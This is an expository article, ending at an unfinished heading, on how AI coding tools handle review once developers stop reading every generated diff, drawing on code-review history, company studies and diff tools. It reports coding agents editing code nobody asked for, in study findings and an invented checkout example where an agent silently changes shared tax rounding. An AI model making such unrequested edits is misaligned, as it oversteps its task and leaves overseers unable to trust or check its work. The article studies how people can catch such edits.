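# How AI coding tools should be designed when developers no longer read every generated change

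## Diffs, pull requests and what code review is for

AI coding tools use a language model to write or change software. Early ones suggested a line or a function at a time, and a programmer looked at each suggestion before it went into the file. Newer ones take on a whole task and return a finished set of edits, often spread over many files. They can produce more edits than anyone has time to read, so programmers accept some after a glance and some without looking. The interfaces for doing this still mostly follow a design from when somebody read every line. People disagree about whether to replace that design, and with what.

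The tools that take on whole tasks are *coding agents*. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes one as a language model in a loop: the model calls a tool, the surrounding software runs it and feeds back the result, and the model goes again until the task counts as complete. The tools let it read and edit files, run commands and run tests. The whole set of edits that an agent or a person proposes for one task is a *change*, and programmers usually look at a change as a *diff*, a display of the lines removed and the lines added, file by file. Here is a small one:

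```diff
 def shipping_cost(order):
-    if order.total > 50:
+    if order.total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 4.95
```

The minus sign marks the removed line, and the plus sign marks its replacement. The other three lines provide context. The change makes shipping free for an order of exactly 50, which previously cost 4.95 to ship.

A diff program compares the text of the old and new files, and has no information about whether the change is ready to ship. The one that the coding assistant CodeBuddy uses finds the longest sequence of lines that both files share in the same order, and marks all other lines as removed or added. It then groups neighbouring edits into *hunks*, which are blocks of changed lines with three lines of context around them. A diff may have one hunk for a change to a single function, or hundreds for a change to a whole system.

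When the edits are ready, the programmer saves them as one or more *commits*, snapshots that stay in the project's history with a short message attached. To add them to the team's shared code, the programmer (or the agent) opens a *pull request*, or PR, which bundles the commits and puts them up for discussion and approval. A server then typically builds the software and runs its tests automatically, which programmers call *continuous integration*. On teams that do human review, a person other than the author also examines the change. If the tests pass and the reviewers approve, someone *merges* the PR, and the change becomes part of the shared code.

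### From a keystroke to a pull request

GitHub released Copilot as a preview in June 2021. GitHub (2021) presented it as a "pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or functions as the user typed. The user pressed one key to accept a suggestion. GitHub promised users in its documentation, as quoted in *GitHub Copilot, an OpenAI Codex-Driven AI Pair Programmer, Opens in Technical Preview*, that they were "always in charge", since they could accept, reject or edit each suggestion. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) calls the oversight of those years implicit, because no suggestion entered the file unless the user explicitly accepted it. Reviewing these suggestions is about as easy as code review gets, because the programmer already has the surrounding function in mind and has to judge only whether a few lines fit where they were about to type.

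The second step was chat-based editing, which the literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026) dates to Cursor in 2023. The programmer describes an edit in words, and the editor shows the result in place as an inline diff, with removals in red and additions in green. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, each edit has its own Keep and Undo buttons. In an example from VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, nine of the ten edits in a file are right, so the user keeps those nine and undoes the other. The programmer didn't write the code, but they can check each hunk against a request they made a moment ago, and the diff mostly fits on one screen.

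At the third step, an agent edits many files at once, and the interface has users accept or reject changes in larger units. Microsoft's Copilot editing feature lets users accept or undo a single chunk, a file, or everything. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a platform for user studies designed to resemble the commercial tools, has accept and reject buttons for each file and for the whole codebase. Users now have to judge whether a set of edits is consistent, including edits in files they have never opened.

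The meaning of "accept" changes here too. With a completion, ignoring the suggestion left the file as it was. Microsoft's VS Code tutorial likewise leads users to believe that an agent's edits are not saved until they accept them. According to the newer VS Code documentation, *Review and revert agent changes*, pending edits are already on disk, the program already runs with them, and Keep only clears the "pending" mark. Edits that the agent makes through terminal commands are never marked as pending. Some sessions also have a setting that keeps every edit automatically after a delay, unless the user hovers over the controls to stop the countdown. If the agent is Claude or Codex, users can't keep or undo edits one by one in the editor window and can only compare saved changes there.

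In the fourth step, a background agent works outside the editor, on a remote machine, and opens a pull request when it finishes. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about these tools, reported in November 2026 that most changes to his projects now arrive this way, from Claude Code or Codex. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents, across over 61,000 projects in six months. The reviewer decides whether to merge finished work without having watched any of it being done.

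*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale of six levels, defined by what the agent may do without permission and what the human must still approve. For agents that run commands, the scale adds a kind of approval separate from accepting the code, in which the person supervises the session and permits the risky steps. At the top level, agents start maintenance work on their own, and people approve only the policies and the exceptions. The paper stresses that the levels describe a way of using an agent, not a product, so the same agent sits low on the scale when a programmer approves every diff and near the top when it works unattended in the cloud.

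### What review was for before agents

Programmers checked each other's code long before AI coding tools existed. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Michael Fagan recalls moving from hardware to software at IBM in 1971. Hardware engineers had good reason to check a design before production, because a mistake cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts. Fagan tried the same with programs, and he says his colleagues ridiculed him for it.

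Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* prescribes a method that looks very formal now. The team has about four people: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Everyone first studies the material alone. They then meet for at most two hours, because people stop noticing errors after that, and one of them explains the logic to the others branch by branch. The meeting is only for finding errors, so the moderator notes each error and its severity, and the group moves on without looking for a fix. Fagan gives a pace of around 150 lines an hour for operating-system code.

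At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements, adding Fagan's inspections to their usual process. The inspections caught 82% of the errors found by the end of six months' use, and unit testing caught the rest. The job took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 predicted by Aetna's estimating software. Fagan was reporting on his own method, and this was a single program, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. He also warned that IBM's data did not represent every situation.

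In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird attributed the slow adoption of traditional code inspection to the time it took and the need for everyone to meet. They cite an earlier finding that scheduling wasted a fifth of an inspection's elapsed time. The practice that replaced it, which they call modern code review, is informal, regular and done through a tool. The author sends a diff to one or two colleagues, who comment beside the lines when they have time. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) notes that review has since become even more centred on tools.

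Review also picked up more purposes. Fagan had resisted this, and he later wrote that his experiments showed that adding even one more objective to an inspection made it markedly worse at finding defects. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023), which compares five studies of what companies expect from review, counts ten motivations in Bacchelli and Bird's paper alone. They include finding defects, improving code that already works (clearer names, dead code removed), spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what is going on, so that nobody can slip in a change "secretly".

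Bacchelli and Bird studied whether reviewers at Microsoft got what they wanted from code review. The study predates coding agents by years, and people wrote and reviewed all the code in it. They observed and interviewed 17 developers during reviews, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the leading motive, ranked first by 44% of the programmers, while 39% ranked code improvement first.

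The most common subject of the comments, however, was code improvement, at 29%. Questions and answers about what the change meant came second, and defects came fourth, at 14%. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned small logic errors like the `>` and `>=` example above, and five concerned security.

According to the researchers, reviewers often didn't understand a change well enough to find deep defects in it. Programmers in the survey rated defect-finding as the goal that needs the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". The review tools offered diffs, comments and coloured syntax, which helped little with this, so reviewers also ran the code, sent emails and, 20% to 40% of the time, went to talk to the author in person.

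A count of comments is a limited measure of what review achieves. One comment that stops a security hole matters more than many about naming. Authors may also tidy their code because they know a colleague will look at it, and the count doesn't include that benefit. The 14% isn't a catch rate either, because nobody knows how many defects the changes contained. Still, the result weakens the case for human review as mainly a filter for bugs, and Bacchelli and Bird themselves warned that relying on it for quality assurance "may be fraught". It does less to weaken the case for review as a way for a second person to get to know the code, but that benefit depends on the second person reading it.

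### Four states of checking

An approved pull request may have had an hour's reading or four seconds', and the approval looks the same either way. So it helps to separate four states that a change can be in when someone merges it:

1. Read closely: a person went through the whole diff and could explain what it does.
2. Skimmed: a person looked at parts of it, or at its general shape, and let it through.
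3. Checked only by machine: tests, a scanner or a second model examined it, and no person looked at the code.
4. Not checked: nobody read it, and no automated check ran.

The border between close reading and skimming is vague, but Willison's (2025) rule in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* is a decent test. He won't commit code for production unless he could explain exactly what it does to somebody else.

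The title of that post refers to "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming in which he would "forget that the code even exists". He told the model what he wanted and pasted error messages back in without comment. When a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects. Karpathy looked at the running program, but he didn't read the code and he mentions no tests, so his projects come under "not checked" on the list above. If he had used a test suite, they would come under "checked only by machine". The teaching site AI Hero points out that the term covers both cases, since vibe coding means leaving the diff unread, whether or not automated checks run.

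Many people now use "vibe coding" to mean any programming done by talking to a model. Jha and colleagues adopt this wider sense, and cite Collins Dictionary's choice of the term as its word of the year for 2025 as a sign of how far it has spread. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, keeps to the original, narrower sense. He argues that programmers who have a model write everything but still review the result and care about its structure are doing "agentic programming" instead. The narrow sense is more useful here because it indicates whether the programmer reviewed the code before it was merged, not just which tool they used.

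The narrow sense doesn't separate careful professionals from careless amateurs, though. The most extreme account in the *Vibe Coding* review comes from Steinberger, a developer who ran about a hundred Codex agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they wrote. Willison, who had drawn the line firmly in 2025, admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) that he no longer reviews every line even of his production code. For routine pieces, he treats the agent like another team in a large company, whose service he would use without reading its source unless something broke. This makes him uneasy because, he notes, Claude Code has no reputation to lose, unlike a team.

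## How much generated code people still read

Willison and Steinberger are only two programmers, and most teams may work quite differently. Finding out requires a company's internal records, which outsiders rarely get to see. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. By April 2026, nobody other than the author had reviewed about a third of the pull requests there.

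### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use. The officer and his colleagues collected the AI tools' logs and 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%.

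The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI need not be the reason, because a boss who asks for twice as many pull requests may get them anyway. So the researchers compared each developer's output after they started using AI with the same developer's output before. Developers started at different times, which left a comparison group in each month: colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The researchers subtracted the change in that group from the change among the new users. Their basic model, for one developer in one month, is:

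```
log(pull requests) = developer's usual level
                     + b × (uses AI) + c × (after June 2025) + error
```

Each bracket on the right is 1 if true and 0 if not. The estimate for *b* was 0.354. Because the model uses logarithms, this means e^0.354 times as many pull requests, or 42% more. Adding a term for each calendar month, to account for anything that affected the whole company that month, lowers the estimate to 22%. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give even smaller estimates, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain also grew the longer people used the tools, which a single average doesn't show. The researchers' preferred estimate is 1.46 times the earlier output at the usage levels of April 2026. I think AI very probably raised the number of pull requests, but nobody can say precisely by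 how much.

The extra pull requests were also longer. The median went from 35 changed lines to 61, which counts against the suspicion that developers hit the target by chopping their work into smaller pieces. It also meant more to read in each one. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. He and colleagues tracked what happened to review:

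| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Their approvals without comments roughly doubled and accounted for nearly all of the increase in their reviews.

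These figures don't reliably separate close reading from skimming. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The figures also count only reviewers other than the author, and an author who had an agent write the code may have read all or none of it before opening the pull request. The 32% without human review is therefore the share that no colleague reviewed, and the share that nobody read could be lower or higher.

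The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and colleagues reviewed 68% of them. By rough arithmetic, people reviewed well over twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. This is only a correlation, since the label may partly reflect how hard a change was.

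Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge, when nine in ten pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and had fallen to about 73 by 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered only because fewer of them went through this slower human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was due to policy rather than tired reviewers.

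The researchers describe the fall in the company's review coverage using a single company-wide trend, not the before-and-after comparison of developers. They do not estimate how much of the fall AI caused.

### What a flat revert rate can show

He et al. found that the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. If less reading let more bad code through, one would expect the share of reverts to rise.

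This is good evidence about faults that break something quickly and visibly. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The revert rate is roughly the share of changes with a fault, times the share of those faults that people notice, times the share of noticed faults that they fix by reverting. As an invented example, suppose 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of those. The revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%. Less reading could plausibly both increase the share of faulty changes and reduce the share of faults that people notice.

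A mistake in the earlier shipping example would be easy to miss. If `>=` were wrong, customers with an order of exactly 50 would get free delivery and have no reason to complain. The shop would lose 4.95 on each of those orders until someone looked at the accounts.

Developers may also patch more and revert less now that an agent can write the patch. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features (2.1 times). That could mean more new bugs or more time to fix old ones, and He and colleagues had no bug-tracker data to tell which. They also checked whether developers had to clean up after their own AI-labelled changes. Within seven days of merging one, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. After controls, the gap between the two was 0.3 points, statistically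 indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.78), so these developers were busier in general. The researchers call this check only suggestive. It misses fixes by anyone else and doesn't show whether a fix touched the same files.

The conclusion that quality did not drop suddenly seems right, but a slow build-up of unnoticed faults, or of code that nobody understands, could produce the same numbers.

The study also covers only one company, where conditions were unusually favourable, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories. In the company's repositories from before 2022, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early starters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company would see. A bank with a thirty-year-old system may have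 much less unread generated code.

### Review at more than 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, at Harvard, studied a much wider sample, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software measures the work of engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data cover 300 million work events from over 700,000 employees at more than 700 companies, between 2021 and March 2026. The press reported the findings in October 2026 and Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, so some figures may have changed.

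The design is similar to the one above but studies companies instead of developers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton used direct measurements of AI use and activity on GitHub to date when each company adopted coding assistants and then agents. They compared companies before and after adoption, using the differences in when companies adopted.

After agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, according to UA.News. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for corrections nearly doubled, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of employees who did reviews rose by 14%.

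To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted completed items in task trackers such as Jira, where teams list the features they plan to build. They found no statistically significant change in how fast teams completed these items, or in how large or complex the items were. This doesn't prove the effect was zero, but companies clearly did not finish 30% more features to match the 30% increase in their code.

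On average, the companies in the Harvard sample put more people on review and accepted longer waits, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied kept its changes moving by having people review a smaller share of them. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that 80% of the companies in the Harvard sample had some form of AI review by March 2026, but that AI wrote only 23% of the review comments. It also reports that AI reviewers took part in 10.8% of pull requests, though UA.News's wording suggests that agents were responsible for those pull requests. If Infobae's description of the figure is correct, 84% coverage by automated review is far from typical.

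Merge times and the rise in comments do not establish that people at these companies read more carefully than before. A pull request that takes ten days to merge may sit unopened for nine of them. If the 35% rise in comments includes comments by AI reviewers, and there were few of those before, then removing the AI's 23% share leaves human comments per pull request almost unchanged (1.35 × 0.77 ≈ 1.04). The doubled rate of requested corrections is better evidence that people were still checking the code, since Infobae attributes those requests to human reviewers.

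### If changes wait for a release anyway

One objection to calling review the bottleneck is that many teams collect merged changes and release them together, perhaps every two weeks, after testing and sign-off. If the next release is on Friday, customers get a change that day whether a colleague approves it on Monday or Wednesday. Faster review would only leave more changes waiting for the release.

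An article from the publisher O'Reilly argues more generally that product decisions, quality assurance, compliance and release processes held up shipping long before AI. Jellyfish listed several of the same causes in a post about an earlier version of the Harvard paper. That version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and also found no significant increase in features shipped.

He and colleagues measured time only up to the merge and had no release records. Their study can show that review delayed merging, but not that it delayed the release of changes to customers.

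Chen and Stratton's 49% figure also covers only the period before the merge. This partly answers the objection, because a queue that forms after merging can't explain an earlier delay. Release schedules could still explain it for teams that hold pull requests open until a release window. But the flat number of finished features is a separate finding, and slow releases or a shortage of decisions about what to build could explain it as well as slow reviews could. Longer reviews and flat output appeared together, which makes slow review a plausible cause of the flat output but doesn't establish it as the cause.

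*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that the most autonomous tools brought a cumulative increase of 180% in commits, 50% in the number of projects and 30% in releases.

Citing the same research, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases with agents that work alongside the developer. Batching alone would hold down the release count, because a team that releases every two weeks makes 26 releases a year however much each one contains. Chen and Stratton's count of finished features is the better measure here.

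O'Reilly also cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, which provides automated builds and tests. Activity grew a great deal on feature branches, where developers keep unmerged work, while throughput on the main branch was flat or falling. Much of the backlog is therefore before the merge, where review happens, though slow automated tests could also cause it.

The objection is probably right about delivery times at some companies. But waiting for a release extends the reviewers' deadline without freeing any more of their hours for reading. The objection does weaken the argument that human review should be dropped because it delays shipping. If a change will wait a week anyway, a colleague with spare time could read it that week without delaying the release.

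### The reasons people give

Human review of agent-written code became more common in a sample of public GitHub projects, unlike at the company above. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) reported that over half of the merged agent-written pull requests in the sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written code. How much oversight this represents depends on who counts as a reviewer. The only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with only the author in 21.5% of human-written ones.

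The rate for agents is higher than the rate for humans if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but lower if they count as an author checking their own work.

To explain the numbers, Agarwal and colleagues studied what programmers write about review. They gathered 38,709 public documents, kept those about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026 (1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles). A language model tagged passages with short codes, each tied to an exact quotation. It did this from three angles: one neutral, one focused on ways AI may harm review, and one focused on ways it may help. The researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

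A common complaint is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Some writers blame the work itself, saying that many programmers enjoy writing code but dislike reviewing it, and that agents leave them with more reviewing. Maintainers of open-source projects describe receiving many poor AI-written contributions that take almost no effort to send but an evening to deal with. Some programmers have deliberately stopped reading generated code because they think an AI reviewer, or the agent checking its own work, can do the job. Others warn that programmers who stop reading also stop learning how their system works, and may not notice the loss until much later.

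All of this is published opinion, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that it over-represents vocal early adopters, companies with something to sell, and people writing with hindsight after something went wrong. A language model may have written some of it. The texts help show which explanations people believe, but can't establish how often each one is true.

In the resulting model, whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises its reviews. The company with the doubled target fits this fairly well, since it chose to introduce automatic approval, and another company with the same agents could have spent the money on reviewers' time.

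## What a line-by-line diff shows and hides

A diff between two saved versions of a project shows every edit to the project's files, including any the agent did not mention. No summary is guaranteed to do this, and it is the best reason to keep using diffs. But a complete list of edits can still be a poor guide to what a change does, partly because of how a program computes the list.

### The shortest list of edits

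Keeping as many lines as possible in their old order, as CodeBuddy's diff program does, gives the shortest possible list of line deletions and insertions:

```
edits = lines in old file + lines in new file − 2 × lines kept
```

Git, which most teams use to store their code's history, computes diffs with a fast method by default and offers a slower one that guarantees the smallest possible diff.

When an agent moves a 20-line function from the top of a 100-line file to the bottom, a line-by-line diff shows 20 deleted lines in red and, further down, 20 added lines in green, as if the agent had deleted one function and written another. If the agent also changed one line of the function during the move, the diff still shows 40 edits, and the changed line looks just like the 19 around it. To find it, the reader has to compare two blocks of code that may not fit on the same screen.

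*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real change to Black, a Python code formatter. The developer moved a three-line block inside an `if` and copied the same block into the branch below it, but Git displayed the change as four deleted lines and 13 added ones.

### An invented checkout

Here is an invented example. An online shop asks a coding agent to add discount codes to its checkout, and the agent changes 1,900 lines in 38 files. Nobody asked it to touch the tax rules. But one of the files is `shared/tax.py`, which holds a function that several parts of the shop use, and there the agent made this edit:

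```diff
 def order_tax(items):
-    return sum(round_cents(item.tax) for item in items)
+    return round_cents(sum(item.tax for item in items))
```

`round_cents` rounds an amount to the nearest cent, with halves going up. The old function rounded the tax on each item and then added the results. The new one adds first and rounds once, on the order total. For three items with tax of 0.335 each, the difference is a cent:

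```
before:  0.34 + 0.34 + 0.34            = 1.02
after:   0.335 + 0.335 + 0.335 = 1.005 → 1.01
```

The diff shows the edit, but most readers would probably miss it. The old and new lines contain the same words in a slightly different order, so the edit looks like tidying. A shop can reasonably round on the total, so nothing about the new line looks wrong. And because a discount changes how much tax a customer owes, readers expect this change to include some tax code.

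The reviewer also has a lot of other code to read. At Fagan's inspection rate of about 150 lines an hour, 1,900 lines take nearly 13 hours, so inspecting one feature would take seven meetings under his two-hour limit.

The file also appears late in the diff, because review tools usually list files alphabetically and `shared/tax.py` comes after everything in the `checkout` folder. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a five-file change with two planted bugs, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the participants. One bug was in a function for discount rates, where `> 2` should have been `>= 2`. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last. If half of the readers found a bug in the first file, those odds would mean that about 26% found it in the last. For the other bug, a missing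 `break` statement, position made no difference.

The effect looks smaller outside the laboratory. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) traced files from 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects to see which ones later needed a bug fix. The share that did rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. Those shares are high because the measure counts any later fix to a file, even one unrelated to the reviewed change. The number of files seems to matter more. Each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file drew a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held from 10 files to 38, the odds would fall by more than 90%, but this is a large extrapolation because the pull requests in the data average little more than two files.

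Changing the order of files in a diff is easy because Git already has a setting for it. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a trial in which 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments when the tool put files in a different order. It is less clear whether the extra comments prevented bugs, because Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later.

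No ordering helps with code that isn't in the diff. Say the shop's refund code, which the agent never touched, still rounds the tax on each item. A customer who buys the three items pays 1.01 in tax, returns them one at a time, and gets 1.02 back. The fault shows up in the refunds, but the refund code appears nowhere in the 38 files, because a diff contains only the changed lines and a few lines around them. To find the problem, a reader has to ask which other code depends on `order_tax` or on the rule it used to follow, and go and look. (Effects outside the files altogether, such as a command that the agent ran on a live database, are missing too.)

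### What developers do with the diff

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Several said they felt distant from the code in a way they hadn't with their own work. One described their understanding of it as "very surface level" and said that even changing a font size had taken quite a while. Another compared working with the code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

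One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues might need to know in a meeting exactly how the code works. Another looked over the method signatures, the lines that give each function's name and inputs, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Checking signatures is a sensible way to catch bloat, but it would miss the change in the shop's code, where `def order_tax(items):` is the same before and after.

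Developers also said in the interviews that when they asked an agent to fix one thing, it sometimes altered others, so they felt they had to review the whole change again after every correction. For example, a reader who has spent two days on the checkout might ask for a clearer message when a discount code has expired. The full diff of the agent's new version might still have about 1,900 lines, and the reader couldn't tell from it whether only the message had changed since the day before.

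Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most of the tasks the developers gave to agents were small. Re-reading must be more of a burden with tasks as large as the checkout, though newer agents may need fewer corrections.

In early 2025, when these tools were new, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues measured how much of an agent's output developers read (*Sharp Tools*, 2025). They watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues in projects the developers knew. Cursor displayed a running log of the agent's steps, inline diffs to accept or reject, and a closing explanation. The developers followed the log live for 84% of their prompts. When the agent changed code, they then read the diffs 67% of the time and the explanation 31% of the time. For 23% of prompts, they checked nothing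 beyond the live log.

Conditions were close to ideal for careful reading because a researcher was on the call, the developers were thinking aloud, and only three of them had used Cursor before. They still skipped the diffs after a third of the responses that changed code. The live watching doesn't seem to have lasted, either. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed that summer never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning as it worked. The two studies used different methods, so they don't establish a trend, but the difference is what one would expect as developers get used to the tools.

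Kumar and colleagues also found that the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts in which users hadn't asked for code changes. The agent's model is long out of date, and current agents may behave better. But a reader isn't looking for unrequested edits, such as the tax edit.

### Repairs that keep the diff

The re-reading problem is the simplest to fix. A tool can save the version a reader last reviewed and compare the next version with that one instead of with the original code. The reader who asked for a clearer message then sees perhaps a dozen lines. If the agent made the tax edit during this round, the reader has a real chance of spotting it. But if the edit was there from the start and the reader missed it, the new diff won't show it. The new lines can also break code that the reader approved the day before, and the short diff leaves that code out, just as the long one leaves out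 the refund code.

#### Sorting edits by purpose

The 1,900 lines surely don't all need the same attention. Some implement discounts, while others are mechanical, such as a function's new name repeated in 25 places, and shouldn't alter what the program does. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes RucTangle, a tool that sorts a finished change into a series of commits, each with one purpose. A model proposes the groups, their order and a message for each. The tool then applies the commits one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load after each one. If they don't, it tries another order, then has the model regroup the changes, and as a last resort joins neighbouring commits. The final code stays identical to what the agent wrote.

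The check is necessary because edits with the same purpose can depend on each other. In the researchers' example, one edit renames an entry in a list of databases and another changes the default to the new name. If the edits are in separate commits, the program crashes after the first commit, whichever edit it contains. On 131 large changes by Claude Opus 4.6, every series of commits from RucTangle passed the check, while four other methods produced series with at least one broken step 20.6% to 37.4% of the time. Passing only means that the tests load, so the code may still be wrong.

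Jiang and colleagues tested the benefit on agents, not people. They asked two other models to repair 453 agent-written changes that had each broken a test. When the models were given the sorted commits and a pointer to the commit that probably caused the failure, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. The evidence about human readers is older. Jiang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim, whose participants answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it in separate groups. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) cites another experiment in which splitting a change led reviewers to report fewer problems that weren't there.

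So sorting probably helps people, as long as the labels are right. *Atomizer* (2026) points out that many sorting methods group edits by code dependencies and miss what the edits are for. A model can infer the purpose, but it may get it wrong. Jiang and colleagues saw a repair agent repeatedly doubt a correct fix because it conflicted with a misleading commit message. In the shop's diff, the tax edit would be hard to miss if it had its own group with the message "round tax on the order total". If it were grouped with the renamed functions under "tidy up shared helpers", it would be even harder to find than in the unsorted diff, because people would be likely to skip a group with that label.

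A tool could check some mechanical edits without relying on the model's description of them. For a renaming, it could automatically apply the same renaming to the old code and compare the result with what the agent produced. Any difference between the two is a change beyond the renaming, and the tool should show it to a person.

#### Stacks of small pull requests

Another approach is to keep each change small. In a stack of pull requests, each one builds on the one below it, and the reviewer sees only the edits that layer adds. GitHub opened the feature to all repositories in July (*Stacked pull requests are now in public preview*, 2026). GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* particularly recommends stacks for agents, which can finish one task, open a pull request, and start the next task on top. Automatic checks run on every layer, and the layers must merge from the bottom up.

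In a stack of pull requests, code that other code relies on goes in the lower layers. This would help the shop, because the edit to `order_tax` would appear near the bottom, in a small pull request about shared functions, where someone might ask what it has to do with discounts.

GitHub claims that people are less likely to skim small pull requests, but gives no data for this. InfoQ (2026), citing the launch announcement, reports that among 1.5 million pull requests, those of 200 to 400 lines had 40% fewer defects than larger ones and were approved three times as fast. But developers don't choose the size of a change at random, so the larger ones may have been harder. Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need later fixes, and that both very small and very large ones did worse. They suggest that a tiny change may not give a reviewer enough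 context.

Splitting the checkout change into pull requests of 200 to 400 lines produces five to ten of them, but reviewers still have 1,900 lines to read. If they were skimming because they had no time, they will likely skim the smaller pull requests too.

#### Comparing structure instead of lines

A syntax-aware diff first parses both versions into trees, in which a function contains statements and a statement contains calls. It then looks for the edits that turn one tree into the other. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) lists the kinds of edit that GumTree, the best-known program of this sort, can report: insert, delete, update and move. For the moved function described earlier, one "move" replaces 40 red and green lines, and an altered line inside the function can stand out. For `order_tax`, the diff would ideally report that the call to `round_cents` moved from inside the sum to outside it, which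 is much closer to what happened than one deleted line and one added line.

Syntax-aware diff programs have existed for over a decade, but most developers still use line diffs. According to Lu and colleagues, this is because a syntax-aware diff needs a parser for every language in a project, must be updated as those languages change, and may fail altogether. These programs also still match syntax trees incorrectly quite often. Lu and colleagues' program, BDiff, compares plain text but also detects moved and copied blocks. On changes with known correct answers, it identified 95.3% of individual edits correctly and got the complete list of edits right 82.4% of the time. It took under a tenth of a second on average, so speed is not a reason to avoid it.

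Even a perfect syntax-aware diff shows only the code that changed, so it could make the tax edit easier to understand and still leave out the refunds.

### Rasoi, a map of the system

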